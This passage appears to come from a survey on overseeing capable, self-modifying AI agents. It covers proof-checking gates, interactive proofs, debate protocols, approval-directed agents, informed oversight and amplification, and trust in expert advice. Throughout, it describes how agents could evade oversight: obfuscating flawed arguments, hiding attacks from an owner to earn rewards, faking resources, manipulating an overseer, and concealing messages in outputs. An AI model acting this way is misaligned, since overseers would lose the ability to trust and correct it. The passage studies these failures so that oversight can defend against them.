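All these impossibility results concern a checker that must give the right answer about every program. An overseer can instead refuse any agent, or any change to an agent, that does not come with a proof of safety it can check. It then only has to decide whether a particular text is a valid proof, which a simple program can do, rather than whether an arbitrary program is safe.

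If the axioms are true, this overseer never approves an unsafe agent, but it also rejects safe agents whose safety nobody has proved. For some of these agents, no proof exists. For example, an old program might either print 1, which counts as success, or run forever, while a new program prints 1 immediately. The new program is an improvement exactly when the old one runs forever. If true axioms could prove every improvement of this kind, anyone could solve the halting problem for such programs by running the old program while searching for a proof, because one of the two would eventually succeed. No algorithm can do this, so some real improvements have no proof. Moser and colleagues point out that any fixed proof checker misses infinitely many of them.

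That result does not show how often an overseer would have to reject something useful. Programmers can often rewrite a program to do the same job in a way that is easier to verify. Everyday practical problems may matter more. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, the agent cannot take a safe action if the proof would be too long for the checker to accept, and if each self-modification needs a new check, the agent has to stop and wait.

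### When checking is cheaper than doing

Requiring proofs can help a weak overseer because checking an answer often takes much less work than producing it. A test devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s shows this with simple arithmetic.

Suppose an agent multiplies two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the answer *C*. The schoolbook method takes 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 multiplications, or a billion. The overseer can check the answer like this:

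1. Choose a column *r* of 1,000 entries, setting each to 0 or 1 by a coin toss.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*, and compare the two columns.

The two columns always match if *C* is correct, and they differ at least half the time if it is wrong. Let *D* be the true product minus *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one nonzero entry, say in column *j*. Suppose every coin toss is fixed except the one for entry *j* of *r*. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the product *Dr*, so at most one of the two values can give a column of zeros and let the error through.

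Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3 million multiplications. Twenty rounds take 60 million, about a seventeenth as many as the schoolbook method. A wrong answer passes all twenty with probability at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, which is less than one in a million. The overseer doesn't need to know how the agent found its answer, or whether the agent is honest.

However, the overseer must toss the coins after the agent has committed to *C*, because an agent that could predict all twenty columns could construct a wrong answer that passes every round. If the agent is good at predicting its overseer, the method's reliability is limited by the source of randomness.

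Letting the overseer ask questions makes more claims checkable. Suppose an agent claims that two large networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The overseer secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles its labels and asks the agent which one it is. An agent with enough computing power can always tell if the networks differ. If they are the same apart from their labels, the agent can only guess and will be right half the time, so the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is again less than one in a million.

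This is an interactive proof, in which a strong prover can convince a weak verifier of true claims but has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one, whatever strategy the prover uses. Around 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, showed that a verifier with a modest amount of time can check any answer that a computer could find with a modest amount of memory, even if finding it would take exponentially long. "Modest" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Complexity theorists call the class of problems solvable with that much memory PSPACE.

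The protocols behind Shamir's result work by turning a computation into algebra. Many claims an overseer cares about depend on human judgement, which nobody can write out in that form. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remark that applying the classical methods would essentially require reading the code that implements the judgement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a more limited lesson to a person questioning a single language model. The person accepts a claim only because it has passed checks, each with a bounded chance of passing something false, and not because the model sounds persuasive.

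### Judging one step of a long argument

Debate uses a second strong agent to find the step that needs checking. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents take turns making short statements about a question, then a human judges which one gave the most true and useful information. One agent wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

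*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One agent writes the change, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first agent defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, where the function calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. The judge only has to look up which version is installed and never reads the rest of the code.

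The judge's share of the work grows slowly with the length of the argument. If the debaters halve the disputed part each round, they can narrow a billion steps to one in 30 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this share as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right decision, and finds that few are enough even for complex tasks. Irving and colleagues had already proved that a judge with limited time can get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate, provided that both debaters play perfectly. A later version of debate covers still harder problems by letting each debater cross-examine a saved copy of the other, which has no record of the debate after it was saved.

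### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Perfect play in a debate can require more computing power than any debater has. In tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*) found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater shows that the number has factors by running a reliable test for primes, which does not reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims must be false. But to say which one, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and repeating the process would amount to factoring the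 number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range, and almost every part the judge looks at will contain no factors.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this case would defeat a debate, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell apart. On a question about icebergs, for example, a dishonest debater could choose a relevant claim that had about an even chance of being false, argue that it supported the wrong answer, and then defend that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the argument rested on many plausible assumptions, some of them false. Honest arguments also grew long. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step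 for the honest side to win.

An honest debater could write out every step of its argument for inspection, as in doubly efficient debate, an earlier protocol by some of the prover-estimator researchers. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the judge needs to consult human judgement on only a small fraction of the steps. But the debaters have to produce the whole argument in a form that people can assess, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to write even when its own reasoning was short. Similarly, an expert may know the answer from experience and have no practical way to explain why to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, an overseer can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power.

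### Debates that reject fragile arguments

In prover-estimator debate, one agent, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge. If the prover named the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

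Suppose the prover divides a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither agent can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 25% chance of being false. The prover has to guess which part to pick, so it probably picks a true one, and the estimator is off by only 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimator will be off by about 6 points, so the prover gains little by hiding a flaw from itself.

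Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this with not too much more computing power than the prover. But an honest prover can lose with a correct argument. If a small error in one part would overturn the conclusion, the estimator can defeat the argument by expressing slight doubt about every part. An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion survives some mistakes. If it has none, the protocol rejects a true claim, as a proof checker does when nobody can find a proof. An earlier version of the paper defined this robustness in a way that introduced an error into the main theorem, which the researchers later corrected. The July 2026 version guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on what the prover does.

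Li and colleagues removed both of these limits in October 2026. In their protocol, one debater supports a claim with smaller claims, and the other either objects that the argument is too fragile or picks a smaller claim to dispute. They imagine a debater who says that most of 99 published papers support a certain conclusion:

- If the debater says that 66 of the papers support it, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong for the conclusion to fail. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has better than a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one, without knowing which they are.
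- If the debater says that 50 papers support it, a single mistake would be enough. A random pick might have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it, so the opponent can object that the argument is too fragile and win.

If the argument has three levels like this, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion. After 300 runs, the chance of missing it is below 1%. The human makes one judgement per run, so 300 in all, while checking every claim at the bottom of the argument would take 99 × 99 × 99, or 970,299. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers can do much better.

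This limit matters for self-modification because arguments that a change is safe are often fragile. "The new agent is safe" may mean that each of a thousand components is safe, so one bad component would make it false. Debate is better suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence. For a claim that depends on every step being right, an overseer is better off with a formal proof, because a computer can check every line.

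### Changes that carry their own proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but an overseer only has to check it, which is routine. The difficulty for the overseer is that the proof relies on axioms about the machine's hardware, its surroundings and what counts as useful, and is only as reliable as those axioms.

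Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, suggests a more modest use of proofs. A person or language model proposes a change to a system and supplies evidence for it. A gate accepts the change only if the evidence shows that it meets a stated policy. People need to trust only the gate, not the proposer, and the gate can be a small proof checker.

Amin's example uses a programming language in which a program can change the rules that run it. The policy requires every change to be a conservative extension, which means roughly that whatever worked before must still give the same result. In this language, (+ 1 2) gives 3, but (2 3 4) has no meaning because 2 is not an operation. One proposed change makes a number in that position multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof that existing programs are unaffected.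 Another change would double every numerical result, so that (+ 1 2) gives 6. The gate refuses it because no proof of conservative extension exists.

The system can even change the gate's policy, but only if a gate one level up approves. This resembles the tower of supervisors that Gumbau Mezquita considers hopeless, but each gate only has to check proofs, so it can be far simpler than whatever proposes the changes. Someone still has to decide what the highest gate will accept. Gumbau Mezquita gives a good reason not to leave that to the agent, which is that anything the agent did would count as safe if the standard of safety changed to match it.

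Amin's example, an interpreter for a small language, shows that a system can rewrite its own rules and keep a proven guarantee. But people wrote those rules and can define them exactly, so the example does not show how to write such a guarantee for an agent whose decision procedure is spread across a neural network.

### What an agent can prove about its own decisions

Amin's other examples of policies include avoiding unsafe instructions, passing a type checker (a program that rules out certain kinds of error) and meeting a written specification. An agent could make similarly exact claims about a change to its decision procedure:

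- The change leaves a named part of the program alone, such as the code that handles a shutdown command.
- The new procedure always reaches a choice within a set number of steps.
- The new procedure never chooses an action on a given list.
- Outside a stated set of situations, the new procedure chooses exactly as the old one did.
- In a given mathematical model of a decision, the new procedure has a higher expected payoff than the old one.

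By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can verify claims like these about behaviour for every program. But an agent that wants approval can write its new code so that the proof is easy. For example, the agent that asks on Monday for permission to leave the visible $1,000 behind on Wednesday could propose a program that first tests whether the situation matches an exact description of the two boxes. If it does, the program takes only the closed box. Otherwise, it runs the old code. The proof that nothing else has changed is then only a few lines long.

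That would settle the overseer's earlier worry that the change was broader than the agent had admitted. The overseer would still have to read each claim literally. For instance, a proof that the shutdown code is unchanged does not show that the agent will let anyone send the shutdown command.

The claim "this change is good" is much harder to prove. The agent can prove that leaving the $1,000 pays better on average if the predictor reads the new code and is right 90% of the time, but it cannot prove from its own code that the predictor exists or is that accurate. It also cannot prove how other people who read the code will respond, or what they might offer an agent they know will leave money behind. Before anyone could prove that the change was good overall, the overseer would have to define "good" for everything the agent might do afterwards, including its later changes to itself.

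## The view that the overseer should judge actions and leave the reasoning alone

People can often tell a good action from a bad one even if they cannot define "good". In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a design that relies only on this ability. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to write down a goal or choose a decision theory for the agent.

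In the simplest version, the agent asks a system that understands ordinary language how the overseer would rate each action from 0 to 1 if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Because the agent mostly predicts these ratings, it can work much faster and more cheaply than a person making each decision.

An approval-directed agent chooses actions by how the overseer would rate them after thinking calmly. The overseer would presumably rate a bribe or threat low, so the agent would not use one to get a high rating.

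### How bad the mistakes would be

An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people who found it would change the goal. Christiano expects mistakes in an approval-directed agent to be milder. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent does careless work and somebody soon notices. He makes an exception for an overseer who approves of actions that conceal the problem.

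He makes a similar argument about the agent's design. A goal-directed agent may never repair a bad decision theory, because it would judge any repair by the theory it already has. An approval-directed agent can rewrite its decision procedure or replace its overseer, as long as the current overseer rates the change highly. In the two-box example, the overseer would rate Monday's request to change the code like any other action.

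An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and its overseer, so, as Christiano admits, the weaker of the two limits the quality of its decisions. A chess program built this way would not play a brilliant sacrifice that its overseer mistook for a blunder.

Overseers also have to account for the agent's uncertainty when they choose ratings. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put, so it drives. The overseer can prevent this by penalising needless caution only slightly. If staying put scores 0.995 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it is not, the agent stays put.

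The claim that mistakes would be mild is less convincing for an agent that searches very hard, because a search for the highest rating is also a search for errors in the ratings. One commenter imagined an agent that shows a simulated overseer every possible sequence of actions and eventually finds one whose description brainwashes the overseer into approving. Christiano replied that the agent should search over single actions, and that the overseer should be smarter than whatever process comes up with them. He also suggested that the agent could choose its own reasoning steps by approval, so that it would not look for rating errors. These replies make the design safer, but they bring back the need for a strong overseer.

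### The decision theory in the scores

An overseer who never writes down a decision theory may still apply one when scoring. Oesterheld works out what follows in a model of a single decision. The agent takes an action *a*, and the overseer then awards a score *R*, which estimates some utility *U*. In Newcomb's problem, *U* can simply be the money. The overseer can estimate it in two ways:

- A conditional score is E[*U* | *a*], the ordinary expected value of *U* given that the agent took action *a*. This is how EDT values an action.
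- An interventional score is E[*U* | do(*a*)]. The expression do(*a*), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models, roughly means that somebody reaches in from outside and sets the action to *a*. The action then has its usual effects but is not evidence about anything that happened earlier. This is how CDT values an action.

In both cases, the overseer also considers any observations of the world and any private information about how to value the result. The agent tries to maximize its expected score, which it can calculate using EDT, as E[*R* | *a*], or CDT, as E[*R* | do(*a*)]. So the agent and its overseer may use different decision theories, and which theory determines the choice depends on what the overseer sees before scoring.

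In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, if the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with, the score is that amount, whichever method the overseer uses. The agent therefore chooses as it would without an overseer, so an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

Now suppose the overseer sees only the choice, because the money goes into an investment that the overseer can't observe. With conditional scoring, the overseer awards 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Even a CDT agent, which can work out these scores in advance, then takes one box, because doing so causes a higher score. With interventional scoring, the overseer assumes the same probability *p* of a full closed box whichever choice the agent makes. If *p* is 0.5, one box scores 500,000 and both boxes score 501,000, so CDT and EDT agents each take both boxes.

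| What the overseer sees | How the overseer scores | CDT agent takes | EDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff | Conditionally | Both boxes | One box |
| The payoff | Interventionally | Both boxes | One box |
| Only the choice | Conditionally | One box | One box |
| Only the choice | Interventionally | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The proof for an overseer who sees the payoff relies on the law of total expectation, which says that the average of someone's future estimate over all the evidence they might receive equals their present estimate. So when an EDT agent averages over everything the overseer might observe, its expected score is E[*U* | *a*], its own estimate of the utility. For a CDT agent, the same step gives E[*U* | do(*a*)]. The overseer's method doesn't affect the result because, once the overseer has seen the payoff, the action adds no information about it.

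If the overseer sees only the choice, the predictor no longer affects the score. The score depends on the action and on private information independent of the action, so E[*R* | do(*a*)] equals E[*R* | *a*]. CDT and EDT agents then agree about which action scores highest, and the overseer's scoring method determines which action that is.

This forces an overseer who believes in CDT to choose between an accurate score and what they regard as the right incentive. They agree that an agent that has just taken both boxes has probably received only $1,000, so the conditional score accurately reflects what the agent achieved. But awarding that score teaches the agent to take one box, which the overseer considers irrational.

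Oesterheld concludes that if people want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory, the overseer should score each action before observing its results. Christiano had already claimed, without proving it, that an agent scored this way would follow the overseer's theory. Scores given before the results are known are less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning.

The model covers only the two extremes, but we can use the same numbers for an overseer who checks the payoff in a random share of cases and otherwise scores the choice alone. If the overseer scores conditionally, a CDT agent that takes both boxes gains 1,000 points when the overseer checks and loses 799,000 when the overseer does not. It therefore takes one box unless the overseer checks more than 99.875% of cases. If the overseer scores interventionally, an EDT agent expects taking one box to gain it 799,000 points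 when the overseer checks and lose it 1,000 otherwise. It therefore takes one box, against the overseer's own theory, if the overseer checks more than one case in 800, so even rare checks can let the agent's theory determine the choice.

### When the agent knows more than the overseer

All these results assume that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. If the overseer instead scores conditionally but sees only the choice and doesn't know about the predictor, it won't treat taking one box as evidence that the closed box is full. It will therefore award 1,000 more for both boxes than for one, just as it would if it scored interventionally. An EDT agent that knows all about the predictor will then take both boxes, at an expected cost of $799,000. The same happens if the overseer knows about the predictor but thinks it is right less than 50.05% of the time.

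The overseer could avoid this loss by waiting to see the money, since scoring it requires no knowledge of predictors. But then the agent's decision theory determines the choice. So if an overseer knows less than the agent, following the advice to score early means accepting some bad scores.

The failure occurs at the step in the proof where the agent averages over what the overseer might know. Averaging works when the overseer has information the agent lacks, but it cannot add to the score a fact the overseer doesn't know. If only the agent knows some fact *k*, an EDT agent scored conditionally on its choice maximises E[*U* | *a*], whereas the overseer would have wanted it to maximise E[*U* | *a*, *k*].

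*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) explains why even an overseer smarter than the agent may not provide the scores the agent needs. The agent must be unable to predict the errors in those scores, because it could exploit any error it could predict. But the agent may have had thoughts while choosing its action that the overseer never had, and these may let it predict the overseer's errors.

In one example, the agent solves a whole Sudoku and hands in part of its solution. The overseer wants to reward partial answers that fit some complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but may find a different solution and be unable to tell whether the agent's part fits any. A second example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The overseer wants strings that the function produces from inputs beginning with 111. The agent can easily make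 one by choosing such an input, but the overseer cannot tell whether the string came from one.

In both examples, the agent could help by handing over the rest of its work. The overseer could check the complete Sudoku, or run the function on the agent's input and compare the outputs. Interactive proofs exploit this advantage, but it disappears when the overseer wants something to be absent. jessicat also considers an overseer who wants strings that do not come from a short input beginning with 111, and one who wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. In these cases, an honest agent has nothing more to hand over. The overseer has to give every cat picture the same score, so an agent that hides messages scores as well as one that doesn't.

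### Actions that work for reasons the overseer can't follow

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, questioned Christiano about this gap in an online exchange. He asked why the overseer couldn't simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale they didn't understand. The agent would then perform no better than its overseer, but the designers could give later agents a stronger overseer.

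Christiano answered that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that intelligent behaviour may depend heavily on such actions. An agent whose overseer rejects them will lose out to agents trained on results alone. A stronger overseer might eventually understand these actions, but by then more capable agents would have found others it could not understand. He also doubted that "only accept actions we understand" was a clear rule, since every action has some consequences that nobody understands.

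Dai then asked why the overseer could not approve an action on the grounds that it visibly worked. Christiano gave the example of an agent that protects a computer system, whose owner rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. The agent can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by hiding them from the owner. Similarly, an agent meant to acquire resources could convince its owner that they have resources that don't exist.

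Dai next suggested that the overseer should rate each action as if they had thought of it themselves. The overseer would sometimes approve an action with bad side effects, but people who make their own decisions sometimes choose such actions too. Christiano thought the cases were different because people who work out a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works, whereas a powerful search can find plans whose faults people would miss. He accepted that people who ran such a search themselves would face the same danger.

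Scoring an action before seeing its results removes the reward for faking those results. But Christiano conceded that an overseer may still approve of the action because similar ones seemed to work in the past, and those successes may have been fake. Dai pointed out that this can happen even when there is no agent to oversee. Someone with an unreliable attack detector might try several defences, find one that only stops the detector from registering attacks, and use it more and more.

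Dai also asked why an agent would try to cause trouble at all. Christiano answered that training adjusts the agent until its actions score well, and that this gives it knowledge about the world that the overseer's own methods may not capture. Another participant described an agent that looks for plans that serve a harmful aim but have a normal-sounding explanation. Giving low ratings to confusing plans would not stop it. Dai replied that further training should favour agents that care only about looking good to the overseer, since they would score higher. He was told that training often fails to find the agent with the highest score.

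Neither of them found a rating rule that avoids the dilemma. An overseer who approves of actions they can't understand risks manipulation, and one who rejects those actions loses some performance. The size of that loss depends on how many useful actions have reasons that people cannot discover, and the exchange contains no evidence about how many do.

### Finding out what the agent knows

Christiano's solution is informed oversight, in which the overseer can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. The overseer could then approve an unfamiliar action without trusting the agent, because the agent would have no private knowledge to exploit.

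Dai remarked that an overseer who understood everything a model did would in effect be programming it by hand, through many small adjustments. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know only which facts the model knows. For example, linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, yet running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

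Reading the agent's thoughts is the most direct method. If an agent looks up other artworks before painting a picture, the overseer can check the list of those artworks for signs of plagiarism. But if the agent memorised them during training, the overseer has to extract the information from the agent's internal numbers. jessicat notes that this requires understanding something about how the particular agent thinks. Christiano wrote that there might be no general way to extract the information.

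The overseer could also reward the agent for explaining itself. Christiano raised the possibility of adding a bonus for informative explanations to the action's score. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when the explanation makes the action look worse. Suppose an action looks worth 10 points but is really worth 2, and a good explanation earns 5. An agent that explains itself gets 7 points (2 + 5), while one that keeps quiet gets 10.

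Saunders proposes that the overseer score each action before reading its explanation, using what it learned from all earlier explanations, and give a bonus only for new information. The first time the agent proposes the misleading action, it gets 10 for the action and 5 for the explanation. The next time, the overseer has already read that explanation, so the agent gets 2 and no bonus. Since each action is a separate episode, the agent has no reason to withhold an explanation to protect its later scores.

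The scheme works only if each explanation helps the overseer recognise a whole class of misleading actions, because otherwise the agent can keep presenting slightly different misleading actions. Saunders also warns that an agent may learn to carry out a deception before it learns to explain it, and that nobody could detect the problem in the meantime. It would be safer for the overseer to read the explanation before letting the agent act, since even one misleading action could do serious harm.

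### An overseer helped by earlier agents

Informed oversight is more plausible if the overseer is more capable than the agent. Christiano proposes to keep the overseer more capable through amplification, in which copies of already trained agents help the overseer. A person first oversees a weak agent. Then the person and many copies of that agent oversee the training of a slightly stronger one, and so on. Each new agent is stronger than any single helper but, if all goes well, weaker than the whole team.

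The wiki page *My understanding of how IDA works* describes a late stage of the full scheme, which is called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). At this stage, a team of copies of the previous agent, coordinated by another copy, produces the ratings for training the next agent. The ratings should match what the human would say after a huge amount of time with error-correcting tools and expert advisers. The team now asks the human only simple questions, such as whether they like chocolate, and the human no longer needs to understand the overall strategy.

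This could raise the limit on performance that Christiano admitted in the original design, because the rating would no longer depend on what one person can work out in a few hours. But several conditions have to hold:

- The team must know everything that the new agent knows. Having more computing power does not guarantee this, since the new agent may have picked up patterns during training that the team's explicit reasoning misses.
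- Agents must improve gradually. A defender of the scheme thought it reasonable to assume that training would stay slow and continuous, so that a team of copies of some earlier agent could always oversee the current one. Dai objected that a better training method might recognise where the changes were heading and jump straight there.
- The team must be hard to fool by accident. Dai noted that training can favour a line of thought simply because it triggers a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. The agent need not intend an attack, so an overseer who reads its thoughts may find nothing suspicious.
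- The scheme must be affordable. If the team costs ten times as much to run as the agent, Christiano estimates that training can consult it for fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions. The agent then has to learn from far fewer ratings, and Dai asked whether it could compete with agents trained in the standard way.

The early stages matter especially because no capable helpers exist yet. The same defender says people would have to rely on tools that let them understand simple models directly. If the first agents hide something from their overseers, they will still go on to rate the next agents.

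## The view that overseers can rely on agents as laypeople rely on experts

Christiano's scheme needs an overseer who knows everything the agent knows. But patients rely on doctors who know more than they do, and take medicines whose chemistry they couldn't explain. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that people also trust financial advisers with their savings despite a conflict of interest over fees, because the advisers' competence outweighs it. An overseer might supervise an agent in the same way, by finding out whether it deserves trust instead of following its reasoning.

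The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on experts blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have good grounds for thinking the expert has them. He listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use when two experts contradict each other: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

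### Arguments and interests

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, so the novice can rarely judge it directly, but can watch how experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Speed and fluency are weaker signs, since lawyers can coach a witness to answer quickly and smoothly.

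Both signs are less reliable for a capable agent. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, dishonest debaters could keep defending an argument whose flaw nobody could locate. An agent trained to be convincing has also had far more coaching than any witness.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A client can ask who pays a human expert and who is liable for mistakes. An agent that asks to change itself has an obvious stake in the answer, but the overseer may have no way to look up its other goals. Goldman also warns that a novice will struggle to detect a bias that a whole field shares, and agents with the same training could share such a bias.

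### Copies that agree

Suppose an agent gives the right answer to 90% of yes-or-no questions, whether the right answer is yes or no. An overseer who starts at even odds and hears "yes" should move to odds of 9 to 1, because the agent is nine times as likely to say yes when that is correct as when it is wrong. If a second agent is equally reliable and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement multiplies the odds by nine again, giving 81 to 1.

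Now suppose the second agent is an exact copy that has seen the same evidence. It will agree whether the first agent is right or wrong, so its agreement leaves the odds unchanged. After hearing from a thousand copies, the overseer should still be only 90% confident. Goldman makes this point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He adds that the result can also hold for less slavish followers. If a follower agrees with the guru 80% of the time, and is no less likely to agree when the guru is wrong, the agreement still adds no support.

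In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. For exact copies, though, the arithmetic depends only on their running the same program on the same input.

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's opinion can add to the first. The second expert may have reached it by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may have looked for objections that the first never considered. A copy of an agent can do both to some extent. If the overseer gives the copy different data, it may avoid a mistake that came from the first agent's data, but it will probably repeat a mistake that comes from the program they share.

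### Credentials and records of an earlier version

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. A certificate for an agent describes the version that was examined. If the agent is later rewritten, the overseer needs a reason to think the certificate still applies.

Goldman thinks that if an expert has proved reliable, people may reasonably infer that those the expert trained have comparable knowledge, though some experts teach better than others. An overseer could similarly infer that a successor built by a reliable agent is comparably reliable. But the overseer would need to know that the agent is good at building successors, which is a different skill from answering questions.

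Track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can judge at first can become one that anybody can check. In 2000, most people could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If somebody repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, novices can infer that this person knows something they don't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works out of tens of thousands.

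Unlike a doctor, software can be copied, so an overseer can run a copy of the new version on a thousand questions before relying on it. The questions should be fresh, because the agent may have stored the answers to old ones.

Some claims never become easy to check. No period of observation can prove that an agent's new version will always accept correction, though a single refusal would disprove it. If that failure would be a disaster, the overseer also can't safely wait for it. And when an agent states only a probability, such as a 1% chance that a change will cause harm, one outcome is weak evidence of whether the probability was right.

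### Deferring to an adviser who has doubts

An overseer who has decided that an agent is an expert could simply match its probabilities. If the agent is 70% confident of something, the overseer would be too. Philosophers call this rule Reflection. It fails when the expert is modest, meaning unsure whether their own opinions are the rational ones. An agent that can compare its decision procedure with alternatives may well be modest, since it may suspect that one of them is better.

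In *Evidence*, Dorst (2016) describes three engineers who share the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. One is 50% confident that it is, and another is 90% confident. The third, Mil, leans towards the first engineer's reading of the evidence but respects the second engineer's expertise, so she settles on 70%. If she then learns that 70% was the rational response to the evidence, she also learns that the engineer who said 90% was wrong. That gives her less reason to lean that way, so she should drop to 60%, because staying at 70% would ignore what she has just learned.

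*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) has a simpler case that shows the conflict exactly, applied here to two versions of an agent. The versions disagree about whether a change is safe, and only one has weighed the evidence correctly. The first is 90% confident that the change is safe, and it is the correct version if the change is safe. The second is 80% confident that the change is unsafe, and it is the correct version if the change is unsafe. Neither is certain which of them is correct. By Reflection, an overseer who learns that the first version is correct should be 90% confident that the change is safe. But the first version is correct only if the change is safe, so the overseer should be 100% confident.

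A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinion that the expert would have after also learning that it was the expert. This gives the right answer of 100%, but it permits deference to an adviser that is always misleading. Suppose the adviser is only 20% confident that the change is safe when it is safe, and only 20% confident that it is unsafe when it is unsafe. On learning that it was the expert, the adviser too would become certain of the truth, so it satisfies the rule. Yet if the adviser bet on the answer it actually considered more likely, it would lose every time.

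### Letting the expert choose

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert make any decision for you, using your goals and the expert's probabilities. In the first case with the two versions, an overseer who thinks both possibilities equally likely expects to break even on a $1 bet about whether the change is safe. Whichever version has weighed the evidence correctly would bet on the truth and win $1. The overseer should therefore let that version choose, even though matching its probability would be a mistake.

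They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition called total trust. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

E[*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*] ≥ *t*,

where E is the overseer's own expectation. If the overseer learns that the expert has a high estimate, the overseer's estimate should be high as well, but the two need not match.

Half of the proof is short. Suppose the condition fails, so that the overseer would expect a plan to earn less than $100 even after learning that the expert expects at least $100. Suppose the choice is between that plan and a guaranteed payment very slightly below $100. The expert picks the plan exactly when its estimate is at least $100, and in those cases the overseer expects the plan to earn less than the guaranteed payment. The overseer would therefore do better to take the payment every time than to let the expert choose.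 The other half of the proof, which is longer, shows that total trust always makes it worthwhile to let the expert choose.

Even if an agent's answers to factual questions deserve trust, its decisions may not. Dorst and colleagues found an example in which an overseer assigns probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27% to three possibilities. The overseer trusts an expert on every yes-or-no claim, in the sense that learning of the expert's high confidence would make the overseer confident too. A plan gains 29 under the first possibility, loses 3 under the second and loses 13 under the third, so the overseer expects it to lose 0.26 on average. The expert may hold any of three opinions, but under each one it expects a gain and goes ahead.

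Trust can also be limited to one subject. People defer to a weather forecaster about rain, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Even within that subject, the adviser can be badly calibrated. *Local Trust* describes an expert who is overconfident when she says 75%, but whose choices are still better than those a person would make without her. An overseer who wants an agent's help with one kind of decision therefore needs to establish much less than total trust.

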